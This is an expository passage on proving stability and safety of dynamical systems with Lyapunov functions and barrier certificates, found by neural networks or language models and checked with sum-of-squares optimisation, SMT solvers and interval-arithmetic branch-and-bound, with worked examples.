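# Neural Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates checked by SMT solvers and sum-of-squares

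## What do Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates prove, and why are they hard to find?

A Lyapunov function is a function of a system's state that proves the system will settle at a resting point. Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced the idea in his 1892 doctoral dissertation, and it remains the main tool for proving that a machine, a market model or an epidemic model returns to rest after a disturbance. A barrier certificate is a newer kind of function that proves a system never enters a forbidden region, for instance that a robot arm never reaches the space where a person stands. Both are certificates, meaning functions that prove a property of the system if they satisfy certain inequalities at every relevant state. The proof is short once the function is known, but finding the function is hard because no general method produces one. In recent years researchers have trained neural networks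 and language models to propose candidates, which a separate program then checks.

### Stability and the region of attraction

The systems in question obey a differential equation dx/dt = f(x). The state x is a list of n numbers (for a pendulum, its angle and its speed), and f gives the direction and rate at which the state moves. A trajectory is the path that the state follows from a given start. An equilibrium is a state where f is zero, so that a system placed there stays there. By convention the coordinates put it at the origin. One small system will serve as the running example:

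dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₂²
dx₂/dt = −x₂³

The origin is stable if, for every distance ε, there is a smaller distance δ such that every trajectory starting within δ of the origin stays within ε of it forever. It is asymptotically stable if, in addition, every trajectory that starts close enough converges to it. It is globally asymptotically stable if it is stable and every trajectory converges to it. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system converges to the origin. A frictionless pendulum hanging at rest is stable but not asymptotically stable, since a small push makes it swing forever. Friction makes it asymptotically stable, but not globally, because a pendulum balanced exactly upside down stays there.

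The usual first test is to replace f near the origin with its best linear approximation and compute the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix. If all of them have negative real part, the origin is asymptotically stable, and if any has positive real part, it is unstable. In the running example the eigenvalues are −1 and 0, so the test is inconclusive because of the zero. The second coordinate does shrink, but only like 1/√(2t), which is slower than any exponential, and a linear approximation cannot capture decay that slow.

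### Lyapunov's conditions

Lyapunov's second method needs neither the linear approximation nor the solutions. It asks for a continuously differentiable function V with three properties:

1. V is zero at the origin and positive everywhere else.
2. The Lie derivative ∇V(x)·f(x), which is the rate of change of V along the motion, is negative everywhere except at the origin.
3. V(x) grows without limit as x moves away to infinity.

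If such a V exists, the origin is globally asymptotically stable. Ahmadi and Parrilo (2013), in *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations*, describe V as an energy-like function. It decreases as energy does in a system with friction, though V need not be a physical energy.

To prove stability, take any radius ε. V has a positive minimum m on the sphere of that radius. Close to the origin V is nearly zero, so some smaller ball contains only states with V below m. A trajectory starting in that ball can never reach the sphere, because V would have to rise to m and it only decreases. To prove convergence, suppose V approached some c > 0 instead of zero. The trajectory would then stay in a bounded set away from the origin, where the Lie derivative has a negative maximum −γ. V would decrease by at least γ per unit of time and eventually fall below zero, which is impossible. So V tends to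 zero and the state tends to the origin. The third property keeps every sublevel set (the set of states where V is at most some constant) bounded. Without it, a trajectory starting far from the origin could run off to infinity while V kept decreasing.

Nowhere does the argument use a formula for the trajectories. The Lie derivative comes from V and f by the chain rule alone.

For the running example, try the squared distance from the origin, V = x₁² + x₂². Its gradient is (2x₁, 2x₂), so the Lie derivative is

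2x₁(−x₁ + x₂²) + 2x₂(−x₂³) = −2x₁² + 2x₁x₂² − 2x₂⁴.

The middle term is positive whenever x₁ is positive and x₂ is not zero, so the sign of the whole expression is not obvious. Since 2ab never exceeds a² + b², setting a = x₁ and b = x₂² shows that the expression is at most −x₁² − x₂⁴, which is negative everywhere except at the origin. (Sum-of-squares methods, covered in the next section, automate this kind of rewriting.) The origin is therefore globally asymptotically stable, which the linear test could not establish. However, the Lie derivative can be very close to zero even away from the origin. At the state (0, 0.01) it is −0.00000002, small enough to cause problems for a checker that works with rounded numbers.

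Definitions vary a little between papers. *Global Lyapunov functions* (Alfarano, Charton and Hayat, 2024) also allows the Lie derivative to be zero away from the origin. Such a V still proves stability, but proving convergence also requires LaSalle's theorem, under which trajectories approach the largest invariant set (one they never leave) where the Lie derivative is zero.

### Certificates for a region

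In the running example, a single V works on the whole plane. Many systems are stable only near their equilibrium, so they have no global certificate. For example, solutions of dx/dt = −x + x³ converge to zero if they start between −1 and 1, and blow up if they start with |x| > 1. With V = x², the Lie derivative is −2x²(1 − x²), which is negative for |x| < 1 except at the origin, so V certifies exactly the interval between −1 and 1.

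With two or more variables, a trajectory can leave the checked region even if V decreases throughout it. Suppose someone checks the running example only on the box |x₁| ≤ 0.5, |x₂| ≤ 1. V decreases at every state in the box except the origin, but at the corner (0.5, 1) x₁ is increasing at rate 0.5, so the trajectory immediately leaves the box and enters states that were not checked. The check does prove convergence from the largest sublevel set that fits inside the box, here the disc V ≤ 0.25. A trajectory starting in the disc cannot leave it, since V would have to rise, so the disc is invariant and lies in the region of attraction. It covers about 39% of the box. In this example trajectories from the whole plane converge, but a check confined to the box cannot prove that.

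Alfarano and colleagues point out that most neural Lyapunov functions are regional certificates. A regional certificate is often enough for a robot that must withstand small knocks, but someone modelling an epidemic may want a global one.

### Barrier certificates

Safety is a different question from stability. A system can settle nicely and pass through a forbidden region on the way, or never settle and still do no harm. In 2004 Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, proposed to prove safety with a function B that meets three conditions:

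1. B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
2. B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state.
3. ∇B(x)·f(x) ≤ 0 at every state where B(x) = 0.

The surface B = 0 then separates the starting states from the unsafe ones, and the third condition is meant to stop trajectories from crossing it upwards. If a disturbance acts on the system, the third condition has to hold for every value the disturbance can take. The system doesn't need to have an equilibrium. The proof covers only trajectories that stay inside the set of states under study, so this set has to be large enough to contain them.

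For the running example, suppose the system can start anywhere within distance 0.5 of the origin and every state with x₁ ≥ 1.5 is unsafe. The function B = V − 1 = x₁² + x₂² − 1 is a barrier certificate. On the starting states V is at most 0.25, so B is at most −0.75. On the unsafe states V is at least 2.25, so B is at least 1.25. On the circle B = 0, the Lie derivative of B equals that of V, which is strictly negative, so no trajectory gets from the small disc to the unsafe half-plane.

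That last strictness matters because the third condition as printed does not guarantee safety. For example, if dx/dt = 1, B = x³, the system starts at −1 and every state from 1 upwards is unsafe, then B is −1 at the start and at least 1 on the unsafe states. B is zero only at x = 0, where its derivative 3x² is also zero, so all three conditions hold, yet the system passes through zero and reaches the unsafe set. Requiring strict inequality wherever B = 0 fixes this, because B must then be falling at any attempted crossing. Requiring ∇B·f ≤ 0 at every state also fixes it, because B then never rises. Prajna and Jadbabaie give this second version as well, but for another reason. If two functions satisfy it, so does any weighted average of them, and optimisation software can search such a convex set efficiently. Fewer functions satisfy this version, though. B = V − 1 satisfies both.

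### Why V is hard to find

Lyapunov functions are hard to find even when they are known to exist. Persidskii in 1937 and Massera in 1949 proved converse theorems, which establish for large classes of systems that a stable system always has a Lyapunov function. It usually has infinitely many. But the proofs construct V from the system's trajectories, typically as a weighted total of the distance from the origin along the whole future path from x. Writing down that V requires solving the differential equation, which V was meant to avoid. Linear systems are the exception. For a stable system dx/dt = Ax, the total is a quadratic function xᵀPx, and the matrix P solves the linear equations AᵀP + PA = −I, where I is the identity matrix. Ahmadi and Parrilo remark that converse theorems offer little practical help beyond the linear case.

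The natural response is to fix a form for V and search for coefficients. If f is a polynomial, surely V can be one too? Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo showed otherwise in *A globally asymptotically stable polynomial vector field with no polynomial Lyapunov function* (2011). Their system has two variables and a single nonlinear term:

dx/dt = −x + xy
dy/dt = −y

The function V = ln(1 + x²) + y² proves it globally asymptotically stable, and each condition can be verified by hand.

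- At the origin, V = ln 1 + 0 = 0. Elsewhere at least one of the two terms is positive and neither is negative.
- If the state goes to infinity then x² or y² does, and V with it, though in the x direction only logarithmically.
- The gradient is (2x/(1 + x²), 2y), so the Lie derivative is 2x²(y − 1)/(1 + x²) − 2y².
- Write s for x²/(1 + x²), a number from 0 up to but not including 1. The Lie derivative becomes −2(y² − sy + s), and completing the square turns this into −2[(y − s/2)² + s(1 − s/4)].
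- If x ≠ 0 then s > 0 and the bracket is positive. If x = 0 then s = 0 and the bracket is y², which is zero only at the origin.

No polynomial can replace the logarithm. Ahmadi and El Khadir (2018) prove this in *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields*, using the explicit solution y(t) = y₀e^(−t) and x(t) = x₀e^(−t)·exp(y₀(1 − e^(−t))). When y starts large, x grows enormously before it decays. From (10, 20), for example, the state reaches x ≈ 66 million, y = 2 after about 2.3 units of time. Meanwhile, the logarithmic V falls from about 405 to 40, while x² + y² rises from 500 to more than 10¹⁵. The trajectory from (k, αk), with α and k above 1, passes through (e^(α(k−1)), α). A polynomial V grows at most like a power of k at the first point and exponentially in k at the second, so for large k it must increase along the trajectory, which a Lyapunov function cannot do.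 The same argument excludes ratios of polynomials. A transformer trained by Alfarano and colleagues later produced a Lyapunov function for this system.

The obstacle here lies far from the origin. With V = x² + y², the Lie derivative is −2x²(1 − y) − 2y², which is negative for all y < 1 except at the origin, so this quadratic certifies the disc of radius 1. But restricting the analysis to a small region does not always help. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients* (2018), also by Ahmadi and El Khadir, presents a degree-seven system in two variables that has no polynomial Lyapunov function even close to the equilibrium.

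Even a stable homogeneous system, in which every term of f has the same degree, can lack a polynomial Lyapunov function. Such systems behave the same way at every scale, which rules out the runaway growth of the previous example, and Ahmadi had conjectured that every stable one has a polynomial V. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, disproved this with a cubic system in the plane, given in polar coordinates by dr/dt = r³(−1 + 5cos 2θ), dθ/dt = r². The state circles the origin, moving outwards in some directions and inwards in others, with a small net drift inwards. The function V = r²·exp(−5 sin 2θ) cancels the back-and-forth motion exactly, leaving a Lie derivative of −2r²V, but to do so it has to vary by a factor of about 22,000 around the unit circle. Liu and Fitzsimmons prove by Fourier analysis that no positive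 homogeneous polynomial of any degree is a Lyapunov function for this system. Ahmadi and El Khadir had shown that every stable homogeneous system has a Lyapunov function that is a ratio of polynomials, but the degree required cannot be bounded in terms of the system's degree and dimension.

### How hard is the stability question itself?

Deciding whether a system is stable is hard even without searching for V. *On the Difficulty of Deciding Asymptotic Stability of Cubic Homogeneous Vector Fields* (Ahmadi, 2011) proves that the problem in its title is strongly NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can always answer correctly in time polynomial in the length of the input. The proof starts from a logic puzzle known to be hard, in which one assigns true or false to variables so that each clause has exactly one true entry. Ahmadi encodes the puzzle as a homogeneous polynomial p of degree four that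 is positive away from the origin exactly when the puzzle has no solution. He then considers the system dx/dt = −∇p, which moves in the direction of steepest descent of p. This system is asymptotically stable exactly when p is positive away from the origin.

Two papers from autumn 2026 go further and prove that no algorithm can decide stability for all polynomial systems with rational coefficients. V. I. Arnold had asked in 1976 whether such an algorithm exists, and he conjectured that none does for high enough degree and dimension. *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (Korda, 2026) proves the conjecture for plain stability. The proof turns each input of a simple model computer into a polynomial system that is stable exactly when the computer eventually halts on that input, and five variables are enough. *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector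 fields is undecidable* (Shevchenko, Liu and Liu, 2026) proves the same for local and global asymptotic stability, in every degree from three upwards once the dimension is large enough. Language models found the core arguments in both papers, and the proof checker Lean has verified the main theorems.

Searching for certificates can still be worthwhile despite these limits. For a stable homogeneous system, trying ratios of polynomials of higher and higher degree will eventually succeed. If the system is not stable, the search runs forever. There is no computable bound on the degree after which one can give up, since such a bound would make stability decidable, so a failed search is no evidence of instability. Hardness theorems also describe the worst case. The dimension at which Shevchenko and colleagues' theorem takes effect is very large and nobody has computed it, and Korda shows that stability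 is decidable for homogeneous systems in the plane. These theorems therefore don't show that a pendulum-sized problem is hard, though it may be hard for a given method.

### Guessing and checking

A candidate V can come from any source. Engineers have long started from a physical energy and adjusted it by hand. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, describes the current alternative of training a neural network on sampled states until it appears to satisfy the inequalities, then using a solver to check that they hold for all states. The proposer (often called the "learner" in papers) is the component that produces a candidate, whether it is a trained network, a transformer or a language model. The checker (also called the "verifier" or "falsifier") is the program that decides whether the candidate meets its inequalities. Nobody needs to trust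 the proposer or understand how it works, because whether V is correct doesn't depend on how it was produced.

The reliability of the result then depends entirely on the checker, which has a harder job than in guess-and-check problems such as factoring. Checking that 8,051 = 83 × 97 takes one multiplication, but a claim that a Lie derivative is negative covers infinitely many states, so testing some of them can't prove it. In the running example, changing the candidate slightly to V = x₁² + 0.2499x₂² makes the Lie derivative positive in a sliver between the curves x₁ = 0.49x₂² and x₁ = 0.51x₂². This V therefore does not prove stability, although the system is as stable as before. The sliver takes up a third of one percent of the square from −1 to 1 in each coordinate, so a hundred random test points in the square would all miss it about 72% of the time.

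An algorithm by Alfred Tarski decides any statement built from polynomial inequalities over the real numbers. Checking a polynomial candidate is therefore decidable even where finding one is not, but the check can be very slow. Ahmadi's proof also shows that it is NP-hard to decide whether a polynomial of degree four is positive away from the origin, and positivity is only the first of Lyapunov's conditions. Tarski's algorithm does not cover candidates that contain exponentials, which include many neural networks.

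A checker is sound if it never accepts a false certificate, and complete if it accepts every correct one, given enough time. Random testing is not sound, as the sliver example shows. Soundness alone is not enough, since a program that rejects every certificate is sound but useless. Unsoundness is still the more serious failing, because an unsound checker can accept a false inequality as proof that a machine is safe. An incomplete checker rejects some correct candidates, but the proposer can offer others.

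## How does sum-of-squares optimisation find and check a certificate?

In the running example, stability depended on whether 2x₁² − 2x₁x₂² + 2x₂⁴ is positive away from the origin, and an inequality chosen by hand proved that it is. Sum-of-squares (SOS) optimisation automates that step by trying to write the polynomial as a sum of squared polynomials, which can never be negative. This condition is stricter than non-negativity, but testing non-negativity itself is NP-hard, while the SOS test reduces to a matrix problem that standard software solves efficiently.

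### From a polynomial to a matrix

Let p be a polynomial of degree 2d, and let z be the vector of all monomials (products of variables, such as x₁x₂²) of degree at most d. Then p is a sum of squares exactly when p = zᵀQz for some positive semidefinite matrix Q, meaning a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalue. Q is called a Gram matrix of p, and its eigenvalues and eigenvectors give the squares.

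For the running example two monomials are enough. With z = (x₁, x₂²), minus the Lie derivative has

Q = [[2, −1], [−1, 2]].

The diagonal of Q holds the coefficients of x₁² and x₂⁴, and each off-diagonal entry is half of the −2 coefficient of x₁x₂². The eigenvalues are 1 and 3, so Q is positive semidefinite, and completing the square gives the sum of squares 2(x₁ − x₂²/2)² + (3/2)x₂⁴. Because the smaller eigenvalue is 1, the polynomial is at least x₁² + x₂⁴, which matches the bound from the hand argument.

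Usually p has many Gram matrices, because different products of monomials can coincide. Pablo Parrilo, in his doctoral thesis of 2000, works through p = 2x₁⁴ + 2x₁³x₂ − x₁²x₂² + 5x₂⁴ with z = (x₁², x₂², x₁x₂). Since x₁² times x₂² equals x₁x₂ squared, one can shift weight between those entries without changing p:

Q = [[2, −λ, 1], [−λ, 5, 0], [1, 0, 2λ − 1]].

At λ = 0, Q has a −1 on its diagonal, so it is not positive semidefinite. Any λ between about 0.77 and 3 makes Q positive semidefinite, and λ = 3 gives p = ½(2x₁² − 3x₂² + x₁x₂)² + ½(x₂² + 3x₁x₂)².

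Finding a positive semidefinite matrix whose entries satisfy given linear equations is a semidefinite program. The problem is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck at a local optimum that isn't global. Gram matrices were known before Parrilo, who combined them with semidefinite programming and applied the result to control problems. The solver uses rounded arithmetic, so its solution may not be an exact certificate, a problem that a later section covers.

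### Searching for V, or checking a given V

Suppose f is a polynomial, and V is a polynomial of some chosen degree with unknown coefficients. The Lie derivative ∇V·f is linear in those coefficients, because f is known. A single semidefinite program can therefore search for V together with Gram matrices for V and −∇V·f. If it succeeds, the Gram matrices prove that V and −∇V·f are nonnegative.

Parrilo tried this on the system dx₁/dt = −x₁ − 2x₂², dx₂/dt = −x₂ − x₁x₂ − 2x₂³. He let V include every term of degree two to four, which gave 12 unknown coefficients, and the two Gram matrices were 5×5 and 8×8. There were many solutions, so he set the solver to keep the higher-degree terms small and obtained V = x₁² + 2x₂². The negative of its Lie derivative is 4x₂² + 2(x₁ + 2x₂²)², which is zero only at the origin.

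SOSTOOLS, a free MATLAB toolbox dating from 2002, translates the sum-of-squares problem into a semidefinite program and translates the solution back. Its user's guide, *SOSTOOLS* (Papachristodoulou, Prajna and colleagues, 2013), describes a function for each of the two uses. `findlyap` takes a polynomial system and a degree, and returns a Lyapunov function or an empty answer. `findsos` takes a single polynomial and returns z and Q if the polynomial is a sum of squares.

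Checking a certificate is easier than finding one, since V is fixed and only the Gram matrices are unknown. Alfarano and colleagues used an SOS checker to test the functions V that their transformer proposed for polynomial systems. When given functions already known to be correct, the checker accepted 89.6% within ten minutes and 95.3% within an hour, and timed out on the rest. They counted every timeout as a wrong answer, so their scores may understate the transformer's accuracy.

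### The small positive term

If the only requirement is that V and −∇V·f be sums of squares, the search can return V = 0 or a V that is zero along a whole line. The usual remedy is to require that V − ε(x₁² + … + xₙ²) be a sum of squares for some fixed ε > 0, which makes V positive away from the origin and makes it grow without limit as x moves away from the origin. The size of ε hardly matters in a global search, because a valid V multiplied by a positive constant is still valid.

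The shape of the extra term does matter. Papachristodoulou and Prajna (2002), in *On the Construction of Lyapunov Functions using the Sum of Squares Decomposition*, studied a system with six variables for which SOSTOOLS found no quadratic V. They moved to degree four, where V has 203 possible terms, and obtained

V = 0.7257x₁² + 1.3x₂⁴ + 2.325x₃² + 1.575x₄² + 0.65x₅⁴ + 1.3x₆².

Near the origin this V grows only like the fourth power of x₂ and x₅, so it would have failed a test that subtracts εx₂². Papachristodoulou and Prajna let the solver choose, for each variable, how to split the subtracted term between a square and a fourth power. Showing that the Lie derivative is strictly negative requires the same care. In the running example the derivative shrinks like x₂⁴ along the x₂ axis, so a test that subtracts ε(x₁² + x₂²) from its negative would wrongly reject the certificate, while subtracting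 ε(x₁² + x₂⁴) works for any ε up to 1.

### Multipliers and proofs for a region

An SOS proof covers every state, which is too much to ask of a system that is stable only near its equilibrium. In the earlier example dx/dt = −x + x³ with V = x², minus the Lie derivative is 2x²(1 − x²). To prove the inequality only where V ≤ γ, one looks for a multiplier, an SOS polynomial s such that

−∇V·f − s·(γ − V) is a sum of squares.

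Wherever V ≤ γ, the subtracted product is non-negative, so −∇V·f must be non-negative. Elsewhere the product may be negative, so the condition doesn't determine the sign of −∇V·f. In this example, choosing s = 2x² reduces the expression to 2(1 − γ)x², which is a sum of squares for every γ up to 1. For each γ below 1, this proves that V strictly decreases along trajectories wherever V ≤ γ, except at the origin. Together these proofs cover the whole interval between −1 and 1.

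Barrier certificates use multipliers for the starting and unsafe sets. In the running example B = x₁² + x₂² − 1, and the unsafe states have x₁ ≥ 1.5. With the constant multiplier 3,

B − 3(x₁ − 1.5) = (x₁ − 1.5)² + x₂² + 1.25,

so B is at least 1.25 on every unsafe state. The starting states satisfy 0.25 − x₁² − x₂² ≥ 0, and −B minus this expression is the constant 0.75, so B is at most −0.75 there.

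Parrilo used a variant to estimate a region of attraction for dx/dt = −x + y, dy/dt = 0.1x − 2y − x² − 0.1x³, with V = x² + y² fixed in advance. He maximised γ subject to (V − γ)(x² + y²) + r·(∇V·f) being a sum of squares, where r is a polynomial that can take either sign. Wherever the Lie derivative ∇V·f is zero, except at the origin, the r term vanishes and V must be at least γ. The Lie derivative is negative near the origin and cannot change sign inside the disc V < γ without passing through zero, so it is negative throughout the disc. The best radius was 2.667, giving a disc with nearly twice the area of the one from an earlier published bound of 1.911. No larger disc works for this V, because the Lie derivative is zero at a state on the edge, near (−2.26, −1.41).

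### When the search stops being convex

In that last problem, every unknown enters linearly. A constraint that contains a product of two unknowns, but is linear in each one separately, is called bilinear. Its solutions may not form a convex set. For example, ab ≤ 1 holds at (3, 0) and (0, 3) but fails at their midpoint (1.5, 1.5), where ab = 2.25. Semidefinite programming requires a convex set of solutions, so it cannot be applied directly to such constraints.

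When V is given and the level γ is unknown, the multiplier condition contains the product s·γ, which is fairly easy to handle. One can fix γ, solve a semidefinite program for s, and then raise or lower γ by bisection. *A numerical Koopman-based framework to estimate regions of attraction* (2026) does this with a V constructed beforehand by a separate numerical method.

If V is also unknown, s·V is a product of two unknowns. Designing a controller u = k(x) for a system dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u adds another such product, because the Lie derivative contains ∇V·g·k and k is unknown too. Parrilo notes that a change of variables removes this product for linear systems with quadratic V, but he saw no reasonably straightforward extension to nonlinear systems.

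The common workaround is to hold V fixed while solving for the multipliers and the controller, then hold those fixed while improving V, and repeat. Olucak and Cunis (2026) note in *On the Practical Implementation of a Sequential Quadratic Programming Algorithm* that this approach needs a valid starting guess, may take many rounds, and in general is not guaranteed to converge. Their method updates all the unknowns together through a series of convex approximations. It needs far fewer rounds in their benchmarks, but they prove convergence only from a start close enough to a solution. *Convex Optimization of Nonlinear Feedback Controllers via Occupation Measures* (2013) avoids products of unknowns by searching for a certificate that proves which states cannot reach a target within a set time under any controller. This search is convex, but the remaining states are only an outer estimate of those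 that can reach the target, so some of them may be unable to reach it.

An advantage of having a proposer guess V first, or V and the controller together, is that it removes these products before the checker starts.

### What sums of squares cannot prove

Some non-negative polynomials are not sums of squares. David Hilbert proved this in the nineteenth century, and showed that the two properties coincide in only three cases: polynomials in one variable, quadratics in any number of variables, and quartics in two variables. A standard example of the gap, due to Theodore Motzkin, has degree six:

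M(x, y) = x⁴y² + x²y⁴ + 1 − 3x²y².

M is never negative, because the average of x⁴y², x²y⁴ and 1 is at least their geometric mean, x²y². If M were a sum of squares of cubic polynomials, none of the cubics could contain x³, because its square would put x⁶ into the sum with nothing to cancel it. The same reasoning then excludes x², then x, and likewise the powers of y. Only 1, xy, x²y and xy² are left, and the only product of two of these that gives x²y² is the square of xy. The coefficient of x²y² in the sum would therefore be non-negative, but in M it is −3. This argument doesn't depend on the constant term, so adding a constant to M, however large, never makes it a sum of squares.

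Multiplying a non-negative polynomial by a positive one can turn it into a sum of squares. Parrilo's solver found that (x² + y² + 1)·M is a sum of five squares, which proves that M is non-negative. Emil Artin proved that every non-negative polynomial has such a multiplier, but the multiplier may have a high degree, which makes the matrix larger. So a failed SOS test is weak evidence against a candidate. It is less clear how often this matters for real Lyapunov functions. Parrilo observes that people who prove positivity by hand nearly always do it by finding squares, and Papachristodoulou and colleagues report that testing for a sum of squares instead of non-negativity often loses nothing.

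A failed search for V is even weaker evidence, because a stable polynomial system may have no polynomial Lyapunov function. On a bounded region, a polynomial system that converges exponentially fast does have one, though its degree may be high.

Dynamics that are not polynomial must first be converted to polynomial form. If f has a denominator that is always positive, multiplying the inequality by it removes the fraction. Sines and cosines can become new variables. Papachristodoulou and Prajna treated a pendulum hanging from a rotating arm by writing u₁ for the sine of its angle and u₂ for the cosine, with the constraint u₁² + u₂² = 1, and found a V containing both. They then left the arm's speed unspecified and searched again. The resulting V proves stability while the squared speed is below 9.9979, and the pendulum loses stability at 10. An exponential u = eˣ also obeys a polynomial differential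 equation, but no polynomial equation relates u to x, so the conversion loses some information.

### The size of the matrix

With n variables and monomials up to degree d, z has C(n + d, d) entries, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The number of unknowns in Q is roughly half the square of the length of z, and there is one equation for each monomial that p could contain.

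| Variables n | Degree d of z | Monomials in z | Distinct entries of Q | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 21 | 15 |
| 6 | 2 | 28 | 406 | 210 |
| 12 | 3 | 455 | 103,740 | 18,564 |

The last row is what a cubic system in 12 variables needs for the Lie derivative of a quartic V.

Many polynomials have few terms and need far fewer monomials. Prajna, Papachristodoulou and colleagues, in *SOSTOOLS and its Control Applications*, describe the standard reduction, which uses the Newton polytope, the smallest convex shape containing the exponents of p. One halves the coordinates of every point in this shape and keeps only the monomials whose exponents lie in the smaller shape. In the running example, the exponents (2, 0), (1, 2) and (0, 4) lie on a line, so the smaller shape is the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 2). Its only whole-number points are its endpoints, which correspond to the monomials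 x₁ and x₂² used above.

### Learned help

The Newton polytope often keeps monomials that the proof doesn't need, and computing it can be slow. In *Neural Sum-of-Squares*, Pelleriti, Spiegel and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict a small z from the polynomial. They made each training example by picking a few monomials for z and a random positive semidefinite Q, then multiplying out zᵀQz. This gave over 100 million polynomials, each with a short list of monomials known to be sufficient.

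The prediction can be wrong, so the program repairs it. It first checks that every term of p is a product of two monomials in the list, and adds monomials until this holds. Then it runs the semidefinite program. If that fails, it enlarges the list in stages, up to the full set from the Newton polytope. A bad prediction increases the running time, by at most a constant factor if the list grows geometrically, but cannot make the program accept a polynomial that the ordinary method would reject.

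On sparse polynomials with 6 variables and degree 20, the average time fell from 1,606 seconds with the Newton polytope to 7.4 seconds with the transformer. On the smallest problems, with 4 variables and degree 6, the transformer was slightly slower. Smaller matrices explain only part of the gain. For dense polynomials with 8 variables and degree 20, the method was 91 times faster even though its repaired list was longer than the Newton polytope's (38 monomials against 32), mainly because computing the polytope takes so long. Without the repairs, the transformer failed on up to 100% of the harder dense and low-rank cases.

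All the test polynomials were synthetic, and most came from the same backward construction, which guarantees that a short list exists. Polynomials from real stability problems may not have one. The transformer also needs a polynomial with known coefficients, so it suits checking a proposed V better than searching for one.

A language model can help with the search by choosing which terms V should contain. In *SLyM* (Fu, Li and You, 2026), the model can choose exponentials, sines and cosines as well as monomials, and a convex program then fits the coefficients. The program imposes the inequalities only at sampled states, which doesn't prove that they hold elsewhere, so each candidate goes through a separate check.

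SOS optimisation applies directly to neural networks whose activation function is a polynomial. For example, a network whose hidden layers square their inputs computes a polynomial, so its Lyapunov or barrier conditions become SOS problems with multipliers, as above. However, the polynomial's degree doubles with each layer. For a cubic system in six variables, a network with three such layers has a Lie derivative of degree ten, and z then has 462 monomials. Most neural candidates use activations such as tanh, which are not polynomials, so they need a different kind of checker.

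## How do SMT solvers and branch-and-bound verifiers check a neural network candidate?

A trained network is a formula like any other, only longer. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, illustrate this with a single neuron, V = tanh(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + b), and the system dx₁/dt = −x₂², dx₂/dt = sin x₁. By the chain rule, the Lie derivative is

(1 − V²)·(−a₁x₂² + a₂ sin x₁).

The candidates in their experiments have two layers and many more terms, but they are built from the same components. The tanh rules out a direct sum-of-squares check, but a computer can calculate guaranteed bounds on tanh over any box of states, and most checkers for neural candidates use such bounds.

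### Searching for a violation

The claim to prove is that V is positive and its Lie derivative negative at every state of a region D except the equilibrium. Checkers turn this claim round and ask whether there is a state x in D, other than the equilibrium, where

V(x) ≤ 0 or ∇V(x)·f(x) ≥ 0.

V passes if no such state exists. Any such state is a counterexample that shows the proposer where the candidate fails. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (Abate, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) splits the question at the "or" and sends each half to the solver separately, because smaller formulas are easier to solve and a solution to either half is enough to reject V. It doesn't need to check that V(0) = 0, because its networks have no constant terms and always return zero at the origin.

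A verifier checks a barrier certificate B by searching for three kinds of counterexample: an unsafe state with B ≤ 0, a starting state with B > 0, and a state with B = 0 where ∇B·f ≥ 0.

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver answers such questions. One part of the solver handles the logic and chooses which side of each "or" to pursue. Another part checks whether any numbers satisfy all the chosen inequalities, and solvers differ most in this part.

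### Exact answers for polynomials

Some solvers, such as Z3, decide polynomial inequalities exactly. Abate and colleagues gave their networks polynomial activations so that they could use such a solver. One of their test systems was the earlier example dx/dt = −x + xy, dy/dt = −y, which has no polynomial Lyapunov function on the whole plane, so they looked for one on the disc of radius 100. Their network had two neurons that square their inputs, so its output was quadratic.

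For the candidate V = x² + y², the solver can return the state (50, 2), where the Lie derivative is +4,992. The candidate V = x² + 2500y² passes because its Lie derivative, 2x²(y − 1) − 5000y², is negative everywhere in the disc except at the origin. This can be checked by hand, using the facts that y − 1 never exceeds y²/4 and that x² is below 10,000 whenever y is not zero. Both answers are exact, so the counterexample is real and the acceptance is a proof.

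The drawback of Z3 is that it does not support functions beyond polynomials, according to *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (2023), which recommends another solver, dReal, for everything else. dReal accepts tanh, sine and exponentials because it works with intervals.

### Interval arithmetic on the running example

Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a range that is certain to contain it. If y lies between a and b, then tanh y lies between tanh a and tanh b, because tanh is increasing. Sums and products of ranges follow similar rules. Rounding each lower end down and each upper end up keeps the true value inside.

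In the running example with V = x₁² + x₂², the Lie derivative is −2x₁² + 2x₁x₂² − 2x₂⁴. On the box where both coordinates lie between 0.5 and 1, the first term is at most −0.5, the second at most 2 and the third at most −0.125, so the sum is at most 1.375. Because this bound is positive, it doesn't prove that the derivative is negative throughout the box, even though the derivative's largest value there is −0.375, at (0.5, 0.5).

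The bound is loose because the three terms reach their largest values at different states. The first is largest at x₁ = 0.5 and the second at x₁ = 1, but the calculation doesn't require x₁ to have the same value in both.

Smaller boxes reduce the error. On [0.75, 1]² the upper bound is 0.242, which is still too high to prove the inequality, but on [0.875, 1]² it is −0.704, which proves the inequality there. To prove it on the whole original box, the verifier cuts the box into quarters. One quarter passes. The verifier cuts each of the other three into quarters again, and all 12 smaller boxes pass, so 13 boxes are enough. Bounding each box and splitting those where the bound is inconclusive is called branch-and-bound.

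Splitting cannot help at the equilibrium, because the upper bound on a box from 0 to h in each coordinate is 2h³, which is positive however small h is. Chang and colleagues therefore exclude a tiny ball around the equilibrium from the search. A later section covers what that leaves unproved.

### Why dReal's error is one-sided

An exact solver for all these functions cannot exist, since the satisfiability question becomes undecidable once formulas may contain the sine function. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, proposed a weaker requirement that a program can meet. The user picks a small positive number δ, and the solver returns one of two answers:

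- "Unsat" means that the formula has no solution.
- "δ-sat" means that a loosened version of the formula has a solution.

Loosening a formula means writing each condition as an equation f = 0 and replacing that equation with |f| ≤ δ. For example, the condition that a Lie derivative is at least 0 loosens to at least −δ. A solver is delta-complete if it always correctly reports either that the formula has no solution or that its loosened version has one. When both are true, the solver may report either.

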